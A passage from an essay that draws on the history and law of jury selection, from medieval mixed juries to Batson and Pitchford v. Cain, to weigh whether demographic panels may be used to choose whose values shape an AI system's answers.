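Because this method favours common ground, it tends to leave out rules that divide the public, which are the ones on which the choice of value source matters most. The participants were also all American, although people elsewhere use the company's models.

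OpenAI's collective alignment project consulted a wider public but gave it less control, because OpenAI staff decided which of the participants' disagreements with the company's rulebook led to changes.

Neither project tested whether the public's involvement made people more willing to accept an answer they disliked. Lower bias is a good result, but it doesn't show that people accept the model's authority. The experiments on committees and juries suggest a simple test, in which researchers could show people the same unwelcome answer and tell only half of them that a representative sample of the public had helped write the rules. The participants would also need to include people from countries and groups that had taken no part in writing them.

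### Acceptance by the person who loses

A decision-maker most needs legitimacy with the people who dislike the decision, since the winners have little reason to object. When a user settles a dispute by choosing a panel that shares their demographic profile, any extra trust in the judgment comes mainly from the user, because the other party sees that their opponent chose the judges.

A retired Catholic man might report a Muslim student's comment on a forum for young mothers. If a panel of older Catholic men removes the comment, he may be satisfied, but the student has good reason to suspect bias, and the mothers may wonder why outsiders are setting their rules. If the panel were made up of young Muslims, the man would be the one to suspect bias. If the man and the student each consulted an AI matched to their own profile, and each AI sided with its user, both could trust their advisers completely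 and still not resolve the dispute.

An average can hide this conflict. Suppose 70% of the forum's members belong to one group, and a panel drawn only from that group raises their legitimacy rating by half a point but lowers everyone else's by a full point. The average rises by 0.05 points (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1). A company that tracked only the average would see a slight improvement and miss the large drop among the other 30%.

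Nobody knows in advance who will lose, so the Norwegian finding supports a panel that includes someone each possible loser would see as like themselves. Small panels often lack such a member. If a group makes up 5% of a community, a random panel of twelve has a 54% chance of including none of its members. With 30 members the chance is 21%, and with 100 it is below 1%. Reserving seats would also solve the problem, but someone would have to decide which groups count.

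However, a panel that includes members of a small group may win that group's acceptance without giving those members much influence. Five people on a panel of 100, for example, will rarely change a majority vote. In the committee experiment, women's presence gave more legitimacy to decisions that went against women. An AI company could similarly win acceptance for a harmful rule by publicising a diverse panel that had little say in it. Anyone relying on a panel's make-up as a reason to trust an AI would also need to know how often its members had changed the rules.

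## What courts have allowed and forbidden in choosing jurors

English courts once reassured people who feared a jury of strangers by filling half the seats from their own community. Lawyers called this a *jury de medietate linguae*, or jury of the half-tongue. It lasted in one form or another for almost 700 years, until 1870.

### Juries that were half foreign

*Fenians, Foreigners and Jury Trials in Ireland, 1865-70* (Howlin, 2010) traces mixed juries to 1190. After riots against Jews in England, Richard I promised one Jewish family that "the peers of the Jews" would decide any claim a Christian brought against them. Ramirez, in *A brief historical overview of the use of the mixed jury*, describes this as a right to a jury with as many Jews as Christians. In a case from about 1200, the king granted someone a double jury of twelve Jews and twelve Christians in return for a riding horse and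 a sparrowhawk.

The king had a financial reason to want these trials to be fair. He could tax or seize the property of Jews whenever he needed money, so a prejudiced jury that awarded a Jewish lender's property to a Christian also cost the Crown money. Ramirez points out that the king had little interest in disputes between two Jews, which went to separate Jewish tribunals.

After Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290, foreign merchants became the Crown's main financiers. A statute of 1353 confirmed their right to mixed juries, which were half foreign and half local if one party was foreign, and entirely foreign if both were. A year later Parliament extended the half-foreign jury to all foreigners, even in cases against the king. In 1414 it required jurors in many cases to own land, which foreigners could not do, and the courts stopped providing mixed juries. Merchants began to leave, and Parliament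 restored the right in 1429. Howlin notes that trade was shrinking across Europe at the time, so the merchants may have had other reasons for leaving.

By the nineteenth century, the foreign jurors were often a poor match for the foreign party. In 1865 a court in Cork tried John McCafferty, an American member of the Fenians, an Irish nationalist movement. The foreign jurors included a Swiss watchmaker, a French professor and an Italian hatter, who had little in common with him except that they were not British. The judges ordered an acquittal on a point of law, so the jurors' sympathies made no difference. In 1858 Simon Bernard, a French refugee accused of helping to bomb Napoleon III's carriage procession, turned down a mixed jury, and twelve Englishmen acquitted him.

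The courts also had to decide who counted as foreign. Maria Manning, a Swiss woman on trial for murder in 1849, asked for a mixed jury, but the judges refused because her marriage to an Englishman had made her a British subject. John Warren, a Fenian from County Cork, had become an American citizen before his trial in 1867. The judges refused him a mixed jury too, because they held that anyone born a British subject remained one for life. Warren dismissed his lawyers, and the jury convicted him. Any system that matches people by identity has to settle such cases, and the person concerned may reject the answer.

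Warren's treatment caused outrage in the United States and helped bring about the Naturalisation Act of 1870, which abolished mixed juries, where half the seats had been reserved for foreigners in some trials. The Act mainly settled who was a British subject, but it also removed several legal differences between subjects and foreigners. In Hansard's *Second Reading*, the Lord Chancellor called the ban on foreigners owning land an "invidious distinction". The Lords approved the clause on juries without recorded debate. Another Act that year allowed foreigners who met the other requirements to sit on ordinary English juries in any trial.

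Mixed juries had meanwhile spread through the British Empire, where they helped whichever group had the power to demand them, which was not always the weaker side. In 1674, a New England jury of six Native Americans and six settlers convicted a Native American man of rape. In 1748, a Black man accused of murder in Maryland asked for a half-foreign jury, and the court ordered the sheriff to summon one, according to the Maryland State Archives. But in colonial Kenya, only Europeans and Americans had a right to a jury, and Africans could not serve on it. From 1935, non-native defendants facing the death penalty in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, could have up to four non-native jurors out of seven.

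### Reserved seats and random selection

Some American scholars have proposed reviving the idea for racial minorities. In 1985 Sheri Lynn Johnson suggested giving defendants a right to three jurors of their own race, and in the 1990s Daniel Van Ness argued for half-and-half juries in racially charged criminal cases. Ramirez proposed "affirmative peremptories", which would let each side choose people to include instead of people to remove. Those choices would form a smaller pool from which the jury would be drawn, so a party could improve its chances of having someone similar on the jury without filling the seats directly.

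In 1978 a British member of Parliament asked the government to provide for equal numbers of Black and White jurors in trials under the Immigration Act. The minister replied only "No" (Hansard, 1978). A royal commission recommended in 1993 that judges be able to reserve up to three jury seats for people from ethnic minorities in exceptional cases, and a senior judge, Robin Auld, made a similar proposal in 2001.

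The government rejected Auld's proposal the following year. It argued that reserved seats would imply that the other jurors were biased, and that the people who filled them might feel they had to represent the defendant or the victim. It also feared new divisions in the jury room. The objection about representation is the strongest, because that pressure would fall on the people the scheme is supposed to include. Sommers's mixed juries had fuller and more accurate discussions, which gives some reason to doubt that reserved seats would divide jurors.

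English judges can't reserve seats on their own initiative either. In *Regina v Ford* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that a trial judge had rightly refused a request for a multiracial jury, because he had no power to order one. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, called random selection the "whole essence of the jury system". Judges could remove jurors who were unable to serve, but not competent jurors to change the jury's makeup. If officials failed to summon people at random, correcting that was the administration's job.

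*R v Tarrant* (1997) shows how strictly English courts apply this principle. A trial judge worried that criminals might intimidate local jurors, so he excluded everyone with an East London postcode. His motive was innocent and had nothing to do with race, and the Court of Appeal saw nothing to suggest that the verdict was wrong. It still overturned the conviction, saying that the choice was between random selection and a "designer jury, pre-selected to some sociological template".

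The court defended random selection partly by relying on an earlier judge, Lord Denning, who claimed that twelve people picked at random are likely to be a cross-section of the public. This is often untrue for small minorities, since a random panel of twelve can easily include none of their members. A better defence is that officials who can design a jury may design a bad one. *The Jury Franchise and Ideals of Citizenship in Interwar Britain* describes ten English towns that had unusual freedom over their juries when women first became eligible. Those in the Midlands regularly seated six women and six men, while those in the south kept their juries all male.

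### How US courts moved from pools to individual jurors

American courts occasionally granted mixed juries too. In *Respublica v. Mesca*, a 1783 murder case against four Italians, Pennsylvania judges held that foreigners had a right to a mixed jury. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that the Constitution contains no such right. By then, the Court was instead stopping governments from excluding people from jury service.

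In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), the Court struck down a state law that allowed only White men to serve on juries. The justices ruled that the law denied the defendant, a Black man convicted of murder, the equal protection that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone. He won the right to a jury from which the state had not excluded Black people, though the jury did not have to include any.

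*Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) applied similar reasoning to women and based it on the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of an impartial jury. Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had volunteered in writing. Women made up 53% of those eligible in the district but no more than 10% of the jury list. The state argued that the defendant, Billy Taylor, had no reason to complain because he was a man. The Court disagreed, because a jury is supposed to bring the judgment of the whole community to a trial, and leaving out women deprives every defendant of that, whether male or female. The fair cross-section requirement comes from this ruling.

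Lawyers could still remove people from a representative pool one at a time. Until 1986, a defendant who suspected racial motives usually had to show that prosecutors had removed Black people in case after case, which few could do. That year the Court decided *Batson v. Kentucky*, in which a prosecutor had used peremptory challenges to remove all four Black people in the pool. It allowed defendants to rely on what had happened at their own trial, and set out a test with three steps:

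1. The defendant points to facts that suggest a racial motive, such as the removal of most of the Black people in the pool.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The defendant can argue that this reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it was the real one.

The Court soon extended the ban to other trials and other lawyers. In 1991 it allowed a White defendant to object to the removal of Black jurors, since the injury to the jurors was the same whatever the defendant's race. It applied the rule to civil trials that same year and to defence lawyers in *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992), a case about White defendants accused of assaulting Black people. The Court did not adopt a narrower rule for the defence suggested by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. Under that rule, courts would first have asked whether the lawyer had produced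 a jury all or nearly all of one race, and whether the removed jurors came from a group that had historically faced discrimination.

### Why a true generalisation is no excuse

Alabama sued a man identified as J.E.B. to establish that he was a child's father and owed support. After challenges for cause, 23 women and ten men remained in the jury pool. The state used nine of its ten peremptory challenges to remove men, apparently expecting them to sympathise with J.E.B. His lawyer used all but one of his challenges to remove women. The resulting jury was all female, and it found that J.E.B. was the father.

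In *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers may not remove jurors because of their sex. According to U.S. Courts' summary, gender cannot serve as a "proxy for bias". Alabama had argued that men and women might see a paternity case differently. The majority doubted the evidence for this, but said that even a generalisation with some truth in it could not justify removing an individual. Lawyers can instead ask prospective jurors about their views, such as whether they sympathise with absent fathers.

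This can be reconciled with *Taylor*, which assumed that women contribute something to a jury that men alone do not. One can believe that excluding all women would make juries worse without believing that any particular woman will vote in a particular way. Inferring the individual's vote from the group's contribution would be an ecological fallacy. The rulings are also compatible with differences between groups as large as those in the London records from the 1920s, because the objection to choosing jurors by sex does not depend on the size of the difference.

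Race, ethnicity and sex get this protection because the Court treats official distinctions based on them as especially suspect. It has not extended the ban to age, occupation or political party. Lawyers may even remove people for a trait that is much more common in one sex, as long as the trait, not sex, is the real reason. The opinion's examples are military experience and working as a nurse.

### The case for keeping peremptory challenges

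Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *J.E.B. v. Alabama*, thought that differences in experience between men and women might produce "a difference in outlook" in the jury room, and that acting on this was not mere stereotyping. He argued that removing a juror because of sex generally does not carry the insult that removing a Black juror may. Justice Scalia added that one side or the other will remove members of almost every group in some case, so no group suffers overall. Scalia's argument works for groups of roughly equal size, such as men and women. But a prosecutor can often remove every member of a small minority, while the defence could not remove every member of the majority.

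In *McCollum*, Justice Thomas followed the Court's precedent but predicted that Black defendants would "rue the day" it began restricting peremptory challenges. He argued that a jury's racial make-up can affect the verdict, and that a Black defendant may need Black jurors to overcome prejudice among the others. The court records from Florida support his factual claim, but they do not show that peremptory challenges help Black defendants on balance, since prosecutors have them too.

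The most practical defence of peremptory challenges is that they can remove jurors who hide their bias or don't recognise it. A person may give a series of hostile answers and then promise to be fair. If the judge accepts the promise and refuses a challenge for cause, only a peremptory challenge can remove that person. Prosecutors and defence lawyers both make this argument. Its weakness is that nobody checks whether the lawyer was right about the person.

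### Why the ban is easy to evade

The *Batson* test depends on judges catching lawyers in a false explanation. In 1995 the Supreme Court said that the reason a lawyer gives at the second step doesn't have to be persuasive or even plausible, and it accepted one man's long hair and beard as a race-neutral reason for a prosecutor to strike him. The judge can still reject an implausible reason at the third step, but that means finding that the lawyer discriminated and then lied. Many judges are reluctant to say this about prosecutors they see every week.

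Comparing jurors usually gives the best evidence that a prosecutor's stated reason for removing one of them is a pretext. If a prosecutor removes a Black woman, citing her brother's criminal record, but keeps a White man whose brother also has one, the stated reason looks false. However, jurors differ in many ways, and the prosecutor can add that the woman arrived late or avoided eye contact.

A prosecutor can also apply a reason evenly and still change the jury's racial make-up. Suppose a pool has ten Black and 30 White members, and three Black members (30%) and three White members (10%) have a close relative with a criminal record. If a prosecutor uses six peremptory challenges to remove them all, she has treated everyone with such a relative alike, but the Black share of the pool falls from 25% to 21%. *Batson* does not forbid this if the relatives' criminal records are her real reason.

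Successful Batson appeals are rare. When two Arizona judges asked their state's highest court to abolish peremptory challenges in 2021, they found only five Arizona cases that appeal courts had reversed over a Batson challenge. Justice Thurgood Marshall had predicted the problem in *Batson* itself. He agreed with the ruling but thought that only abolishing peremptory challenges would end their discriminatory use.

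### Four responses

Washington state kept peremptory challenges but changed the test in 2018. Under its General Rule 37, a lawyer can object to a single removal without first showing a pattern, and the other side must then explain it. The judge must keep the juror if an objective observer, aware of unconscious and institutional bias, could view race or ethnicity as a factor in the removal, even without finding that anyone meant to discriminate.

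The rule also lists reasons that judges must presume invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude minorities. They include distrust of the police, a close relationship with someone who has a criminal conviction, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, and having a child outside marriage. This makes it harder for lawyers to use a close proxy for race. However, a prosecutor may also have to keep a juror whose distrust of the police is strong and relevant to the case, unless that distrust justifies a challenge for cause.

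California adopted a similar law for criminal trials in 2020. Its judges ask whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would view race as a factor, which is harder to show than Washington's "could". The law also lists reasons it presumes invalid, and a lawyer can rely on one only with clear and convincing evidence that it had nothing to do with the juror's group. It covers sexual orientation and religious affiliation as well as race and sex, so it protects more of the traits in a typical demographic profile than federal law does. Connecticut and New Jersey have also dropped the first step of the *Batson* test.

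Arizona's judges went further and ended peremptory challenges altogether in 2022. A working group of the state's bar association had recommended a rule like Washington's, and nearly all the lawyers who commented on abolition opposed it. The court abolished the challenges in an order that gave no reasons.

Canada had abolished peremptory challenges in 2019. The year before, a jury acquitted Gerald Stanley, a White farmer in Saskatchewan, of killing Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. Stanley's lawyers had used peremptory challenges to remove the people in the pool who looked Indigenous. Parliament also had judges, rather than two laypeople, decide challenges for cause, and allowed judges to set jurors aside to maintain public confidence in the justice system. Pardeep Chouhan, whose jury selection was due to start on the day the changes took effect, argued that abolishing peremptory challenges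 violated his right to an impartial jury. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected his claim in 2021. The justices disagreed about whether judges could use their power to set jurors aside to make juries more diverse, which is close to what *Ford* forbids in England.

### What minority defendants might lose

In *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, Harawa (2025) argues that supporters of abolishing peremptory challenges have concentrated on the prospective jurors whom lawyers remove and neglected defendants, who in the United States are disproportionately poor and from racial minorities. A defendant who senses that a juror despises him may be unable to prove it, and without a peremptory challenge he must accept that juror. An experiment in a federal court, published in 1978, found that most peremptory challenges did not affect the verdict, but they probably did in a significant minority of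 cases. Harawa thinks that even a modest protection against wrongful conviction is worth keeping.

Defence lawyers in Arizona disagreed about how much protection peremptory strikes gave. The National Lawyers Guild warned that abolishing them would mean relying on jurors to recognise their own biases and on judges to remove biased jurors, and that neither does this well. Arizona Attorneys for Criminal Justice also preferred a stricter version of *Batson*, but thought abolition might be better if the only alternative was to let prosecutors keep removing people by race or sex.

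Harawa also values the control that peremptory challenges give defendants. Police, prosecutors and judges make nearly all the decisions in a criminal case, while the defendant mostly sits in silence. Telling a lawyer to remove someone "because they do not like the look of them" gives the defendant at least some power. This argument is the closest to the one for letting users choose an AI's values, and it has the same weakness. The removed person also has an interest, and racial prejudice often begins with a dislike of someone's looks.

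Abolishing peremptory strikes may also change the make-up of juries less than supporters expect. Most states bar people with felony convictions from serving. About 8% of people in the United States have a felony conviction, but close to a quarter of Black people do. Low pay for jury service keeps poorer people away, and courts that rely on voter lists miss people who have not registered. Harawa expects some discrimination to move to challenges for cause. He cites research by Thomas Frampton, who found that prosecutors in 317 Louisiana trials were more than three times as likely to remove a Black person for cause as a White person. In 83 Mississippi trials, prosecutors were nearly seven times as likely to try to remove a Black person for cause.

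These figures show that challenges for cause already affect Black people much more, but they don't show that abolishing peremptory challenges would make this worse. Both states allowed peremptory challenges at the time, so there are no data from after abolition. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in people's answers, such as opposition to the death penalty, although deciding which answers disqualify a juror is open to bias. Arizona is a better test, and the conviction gap between Hispanic and other defendants narrowed there after the reform. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers only the first years in one state and other rules changed during that time.

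Harawa prefers either strengthening the *Batson* test or ending peremptory challenges for prosecutors but not for defendants. Many American colonies gave these challenges only to defendants. Some states extended them to prosecutors in the nineteenth century, once the states could no longer exclude Black jurors by law. Parisa Dehghani-Tafti, the elected prosecutor in Arlington, Virginia, has largely given them up voluntarily, though her office still uses one if a judge refuses a lawful challenge for cause.

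A one-sided rule would protect minority defendants from prosecutors, but it would leave a White defendant free to try to remove Black jurors in a case with a Black victim. Harawa replies that judges could still uphold Batson challenges against the defence, that nobody has shown the problem is common, and that discrimination by the state sends a worse message. These points are reasonable, but in Stanley's trial it was the defence that removed the jurors.

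### Pitchford v. Cain

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). Terry Pitchford, who is Black, was 18 when he and another teenager robbed a grocery store near Grenada, Mississippi, in 2004. The other teenager shot and killed the White owner. At Pitchford's trial for capital murder, the prosecutor removed four of the five Black people who came up for selection. The jury of eleven White people and one Black person sentenced him to death. About 40% of the county's residents were Black, and a jury drawn at random from such a population would have at most one Black member only about 2% of the time. The prosecutor's removals don't account for the whole disparity, since the defence complained that the pool was already too White.

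When Pitchford's lawyers objected, the prosecutor said that one of the four had come back late from lunch, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the last was too similar to Pitchford because both were young unmarried fathers. The judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on without deciding whether it was the real one. Pitchford's lawyers raised the objection again at the end of jury selection, and the judge told them their arguments were already "clear in the record". The Mississippi Supreme Court later ruled that they had given up the right to argue that the reasons were pretexts by not doing so at trial.

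On May 28, 2026, the justices held five to four that this ruling was unreasonable. Federal law lets federal courts overturn such a state ruling only if it is unreasonable, not merely wrong. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the trial judge skipped the third step of *Batson*, and that Pitchford had not waived his chance to challenge the prosecutor's reasons. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts. It did not order a new trial, change the *Batson* test, or decide whether the prosecutor had removed anyone because of race.

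Justice Gorsuch, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Pitchford's lawyers had only repeated a statistical point and had never compared the removed jurors with White jurors who stayed. One of the lawyers later said that she had failed to challenge the reasons for the removals as pretexts. Her statement counts against the majority's account, but the judge still never ruled on whether the reasons were genuine. Gorsuch also called the judgment narrow, and the majority's own wording supports him on this.

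The case shows how much *Batson* depends on a few minutes of argument in a busy courtroom. Doug Evans, the district attorney whose office tried Pitchford, also prosecuted Curtis Flowers, whose murder conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2019 because of a racially motivated removal. Journalists who examined 26 years of trials found that Evans's office had removed Black people at nearly 4.5 times the rate of White people, a pattern that could not have been seen in any single trial. Washington's rule would have required a judge to presume that a brother's conviction was an invalid reason for two of the four removals, and that being an unmarried father was an invalid reason for removing the last man.

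## Where demographic selection of an AI's values should be forbidden

Jury law binds judges, lawyers and legislatures, not companies that pick raters. No US or European court appears to have ruled on whether a developer may use race, sex or religion to choose who sets an AI's values. Other laws cover parts of the process by protecting people who apply for rating work, people whose personal data a system uses, and people being judged by an employer, landlord or government. These laws leave gaps and forbid some things that look harmless, so they don't settle what the law should forbid.

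### Hiring raters by race or sex

The closest US case involves the Parker Group, a telemarketing firm that phoned voters for candidates before the November 1994 elections. For about a tenth of its get-out-the-vote calls, it had Black employees call Black voters and White employees call White voters, with separate scripts and in separate rooms. According to *Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 1997), the theory was that voters would identify more readily with voices of their own race. The firm did this only when clients asked, and the mayor of Birmingham was apparently one of them. Shirley Ferrill, a Black temporary worker who made these calls, sued.

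In *Ferrill v. The Parker Group, Inc.* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit accepted that The Parker Group bore Black people no ill will. It still held the firm liable, because basing a job assignment on race is intentional discrimination whatever the motive. Ferrill kept $500 in compensation, but the court cancelled $4,000 in punitive damages, which require malice or reckless indifference.

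A developer who recruits Black raters to supply Black judgments also assumes that race affects how well someone can do the job. The developer could reply that Ferrill was reading a script, whereas raters are hired for their own judgment. That difference is real, and evidence that people react more strongly to insults against their own group gives it some support. But the court refused to create any exception for race, although an earlier ruling had suggested one for casting actors.

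Ferrill sued under Section 1981, an 1866 law that bans race discrimination in making contracts. She could not sue the firm under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, because a placement agency employed her. Many raters work through online platforms as independent contractors, whom Title VII does not cover. Section 1981 can protect them only against race discrimination, so a platform would risk a federal claim if it turned away Black freelancers but might not if it turned away men.

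Title VII protects raters who are employees. It lets an employer select them by sex, religion or national origin if the trait is reasonably necessary to the business, but never by race. A developer might invoke this exception by arguing that only women can supply women's judgments. Courts read the exception very narrowly, and the small differences between men's and women's ratings would make the argument hard to prove.

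A customer's wishes don't excuse discrimination either. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, explains in a 2006 manual that if an employer asks a recruitment agency not to refer people of a certain race and the agency complies, both are liable. Mondaq's *DOJ and EEOC Issue Guidance Regarding Unlawful DEI-Related Discrimination* quotes more recent guidance that treats a client's discriminatory preferences like the employer's own. The law firm McDermott therefore advises employers to be careful when customers ask for the demographics of the people working on their projects. An AI company that sells made-to-order panels would get such requests all the time.

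Good intentions are little defence for selecting people by race or sex. The EEOC's *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2026), a leaflet about diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, stresses that Title VII protects all racial groups and both sexes equally. Section 1981 can also apply outside employment. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2024 case in which the Eleventh Circuit applied it to a contest that offered venture capital only to Black women. The judges found, by two votes to one, that the contest was substantially likely to be unlawful. A paid rating task open only to Black women looks much like that contest.

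This also affects developers who only want a representative panel. A company that fills quotas to match the census will at some point have to refuse a qualified applicant because the places for her race are full. It would be safer to invite people at random, accept everyone who qualifies and adjust the weight of each group's ratings afterwards, since nobody would then lose a contract because of race. The EEOC's manual also allows employers to advertise where under-represented groups will see the job.

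Developers might defend demographic selection as free speech, arguing that deciding whose judgment shapes a chatbot's answers is like deciding who edits a newspaper. The Parker Group made a similar argument about its clients' political messages, but the court declined to consider it because the company first raised it on appeal.

### When nobody is hired

A user who tells a chatbot to answer as a Korean grandmother has not hired a Korean grandmother or turned anyone else away, so employment law gives nobody a claim. The twelve-seat panels of Gordon and colleagues fall between this case and hiring. Real people rated the comments for pay, and the panel designer later decided whose ratings would count. A rater the designer leaves out loses no income and probably never finds out.

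The law restricts a developer who recruits Black people and asks for their opinions, but not one who prompts a model to imitate them, even though models prompted this way often produce stereotypes. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore choose imitation, the less accurate method.

The closest dispute over letting users choose concerns taxi apps. In 2023 Lyft began matching women and nonbinary passengers with women and nonbinary drivers, and Uber later offered a similar option. Two male drivers, Almond and Ruud, sued Uber under the Unruh Act, a California law against discrimination by businesses (*Class Action Complaint*, 2025), and other drivers sued Lyft. Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women’s Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026) reports that the suits sought $4,000 for each male driver and that there could be hundreds of thousands of these drivers.

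The men complained of lost income and of the stereotype that men are more dangerous than women. They argued that Lyft had no reason to assume that drivers with excellent ratings could not give women "peace of mind", according to Courthouse News Service. Replacing the drivers with simulated raters would remove the complaint about income but leave the one about stereotyping.

The court never decided whether such matching is legal. According to the Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026), the judge sent the drivers to private arbitration and then let them drop the suits, so they can sue again. Federal law might not help them much as customers of the app. The Heritage Foundation's *Uber’s New “Women Preferences” Program Violates Civil Rights Law*, which argues against the programme, concedes that the federal ban on discrimination in public accommodations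 covers race but not sex.

### Sensitive data in Europe

European law focuses more on the information that identity matching needs. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies from processing data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies. A rating service would most likely rely on the exception for the person's explicit consent. Article 9 doesn't list sex or age, so of the three traits on the twelve-seat form, race and politics get extra protection and gender generally does not.

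In 2022 the EU's highest court held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal sensitive personal facts indirectly, as the name of someone's partner can reveal sexual orientation. A user who writes "answer as a Catholic like me" has disclosed a religious belief, and one who repeatedly asks for the Catholic view may have disclosed one indirectly.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no rule about whose values a model may follow. It does ban systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion or politics, so a service could not scan a user's face to choose a demographically matching panel. The Act classes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Training data for such software must suit the people it will assess, and developers must manage how they label the data, but the Act does not regulate whose judgments the labels should express.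 It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### Government use of race

The US Constitution restricts governments much more than companies. When a public body classifies people by race, it needs a compelling reason and a close fit between the classification and its goal. In 2023 the Supreme Court found that the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this test. Chief Justice Roberts objected to the assumption that students of the same race think alike. But he allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

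Reserving seats on a public agency's rating panel for particular races rests on nearly the same assumption, so courts would probably reject it. An agency that looked for raters with direct experience of homelessness or of police searches would have a stronger legal case, because it could ask each person about that experience.

Some older case law supports race-conscious choices. In 1996 another federal appeals court allowed an Illinois prison boot camp to prefer a Black applicant for a senior post, because experts testified that Black inmates would not cooperate unless some of those in charge were Black. Two years later the same court refused to extend this reasoning to firefighters, for lack of evidence that White firefighters could not do the job. A government that wanted race-matched raters would need similar proof that people reject a mixed panel, and research on perceived legitimacy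 suggests they do not.

A recent U.S. Supreme Court order, *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), settles less of the matter than some commentators think. The majority decided only that Alabama could use a disputed congressional map while its appeal continued, and three justices dissented. The phrase "our colorblind Constitution" appears once, in an opening sentence about an earlier voting case. Raw Story's *Supreme Court's 'catchy' ruling may signal 'death' of a key right* (2026) nevertheless reports the view of Mark Joseph Stern, a legal writer at *Slate*, that the Court declared the Constitution colorblind on June 2, 2026.

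Still, the order repeats a new rule that people who challenge a map as racially unfair may not use race as a criterion in drawing the alternative. A public agency could face the same objection if it reserved seats for the under-represented race to correct a biased panel.

### Three positions

One position is that users should decide, as they do when choosing human advisers. To ban certain sources of values, a government would have to supervise what its citizens ask a chatbot. The best legal support for this position comes from Britain. In 1981 two businessmen agreed that three respected members of the Ismaili community, a branch of Shia Islam, would settle any dispute over their joint venture. When a dispute arose years later, one of the businessmen appointed a retired judge who was not Ismaili and argued that a ban on religious discrimination in employment had made the requirement void.

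In *Jivraj v Hashwani* (2011), the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld a requirement that arbitrators be Ismaili, because arbitrators are independent decision-makers, not employees, and so fell outside the ban on religious discrimination in employment. The majority added that the requirement would have been lawful even if the ban had applied, since the parties could reasonably have more confidence in a procedure run by Ismailis. But both parties had agreed to the requirement in advance, and it drew on an established Ismaili tradition of resolving disputes, so the case does not support letting one party choose the panel alone. Raters who follow a company's detailed instructions are less independent than arbitrators, and a court might well treat them as employees.

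The opposite position is to ban selection by legally protected traits, such as race, sex and religion, in every setting. This rule would be simple, and courts would not have to guess motives. It would also stop companies from promoting the idea that each race or sex has its own morality. But it would prevent a woman from asking how other women would read a threatening message. It would be hard to apply to religion, which is both a trait and a set of beliefs that people can reasonably ask about. It would also still allow selection by political affiliation, which predicts many opinions better than race or sex does.

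A third position allows selection when the consequences fall on the person choosing and forbids it when they fall on someone who has not agreed. This fits the reasons for restricting jury selection better than the other two positions do. But many cases are in between, such as when a father takes an AI's advice about his daughter's marriage.

The best answer to this difficulty is to regulate what people do with the advice. Discrimination law already forbids managers from firing someone because of race, whatever advice they received. Additional rules would be needed mainly for systems whose normal function is to make, score or recommend decisions about other people.

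### Which objections carry over from jury law

American courts restrict jury selection partly to protect the people whom lawyers remove. This reason applies only weakly to choosing who sets an AI's values. A rejected juror loses a role in public life, while a rejected rater loses a small fee, and a simulated panel excludes no particular person. The case for forbidding demographic selection is stronger when an AI system sets rules for a whole public. *Taylor v. Louisiana* rested on the loss to everyone when a jury system leaves out women, and an AI system for national benefits that ignored women's judgments would cause a similar loss.

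The harm to the person judged carries over fully to AI, which can multiply it. A lawyer's choice of jurors affects one trial, but a company can use one panel for every decision. If the panel's leanings lowered the approval rate by 2 percentage points, no single applicant could detect it, but 1,000 fewer people would be approved out of 50,000 applicants.

Under *J.E.B.*, a generalisation about a group does not excuse discrimination, even if it is partly true. The same principle should apply when an AI judges other people, because they deserve a decision on their own case however well a group average predicts the result. It makes less sense for private advice, which the user can reject.

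### Four cases

The table shows what each position would allow if "user" means whoever operates or instructs the system.

| Case | Let users decide | Ban protected traits | Ask who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adviser | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Minority community's forum | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed with safeguards |
| Landlord's tenant screening | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
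| Benefits agency | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Suppose a Sikh widower asks a chatbot whether remarrying would be disrespectful to his late wife, and sets it to reflect the judgment of older Sikhs. He can ignore the answer, so a ban on this setting would mainly protect other Sikhs from having their views caricatured. That harm is real, but the company can reduce it by telling him that the older Sikhs are simulated and by asking what matters to him. If the company advertises the setting as what Sikhs think without having tested it, laws against misleading customers are a better remedy than a ban.

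Suppose Black women who have suffered online abuse run a forum and want people like themselves to decide what stays up. A total ban on demographic selection would force them to accept the standards of the wider public, which they set up the forum to avoid. A person whose comment they remove loses little and can post elsewhere. As safeguards, the forum should publish its standard and let outsiders appeal. These safeguards would matter more if the forum became the main place to find work in a town.

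Paying only Black women to rate comments could violate Section 1981, as the venture-capital case suggests. The forum could instead recruit active members who have experienced the abuse in question, whatever their race. This may also be closer to what such communities want. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators why they had given some groups more seats, the most common reason, mentioned by seven moderators, was the group's relevant experience or knowledge.

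The landlord uses an AI to score applicants' messages for how considerate a neighbour each would be, and he picks a panel of raters who resemble his present tenants, most of them White and retired. His case is different because the applicants bear the result, and they have not agreed to the panel or even heard of it. The Fair Housing Act forbids him to refuse someone because of race, religion, sex or having children, but he would reply that every applicant faced the same panel.

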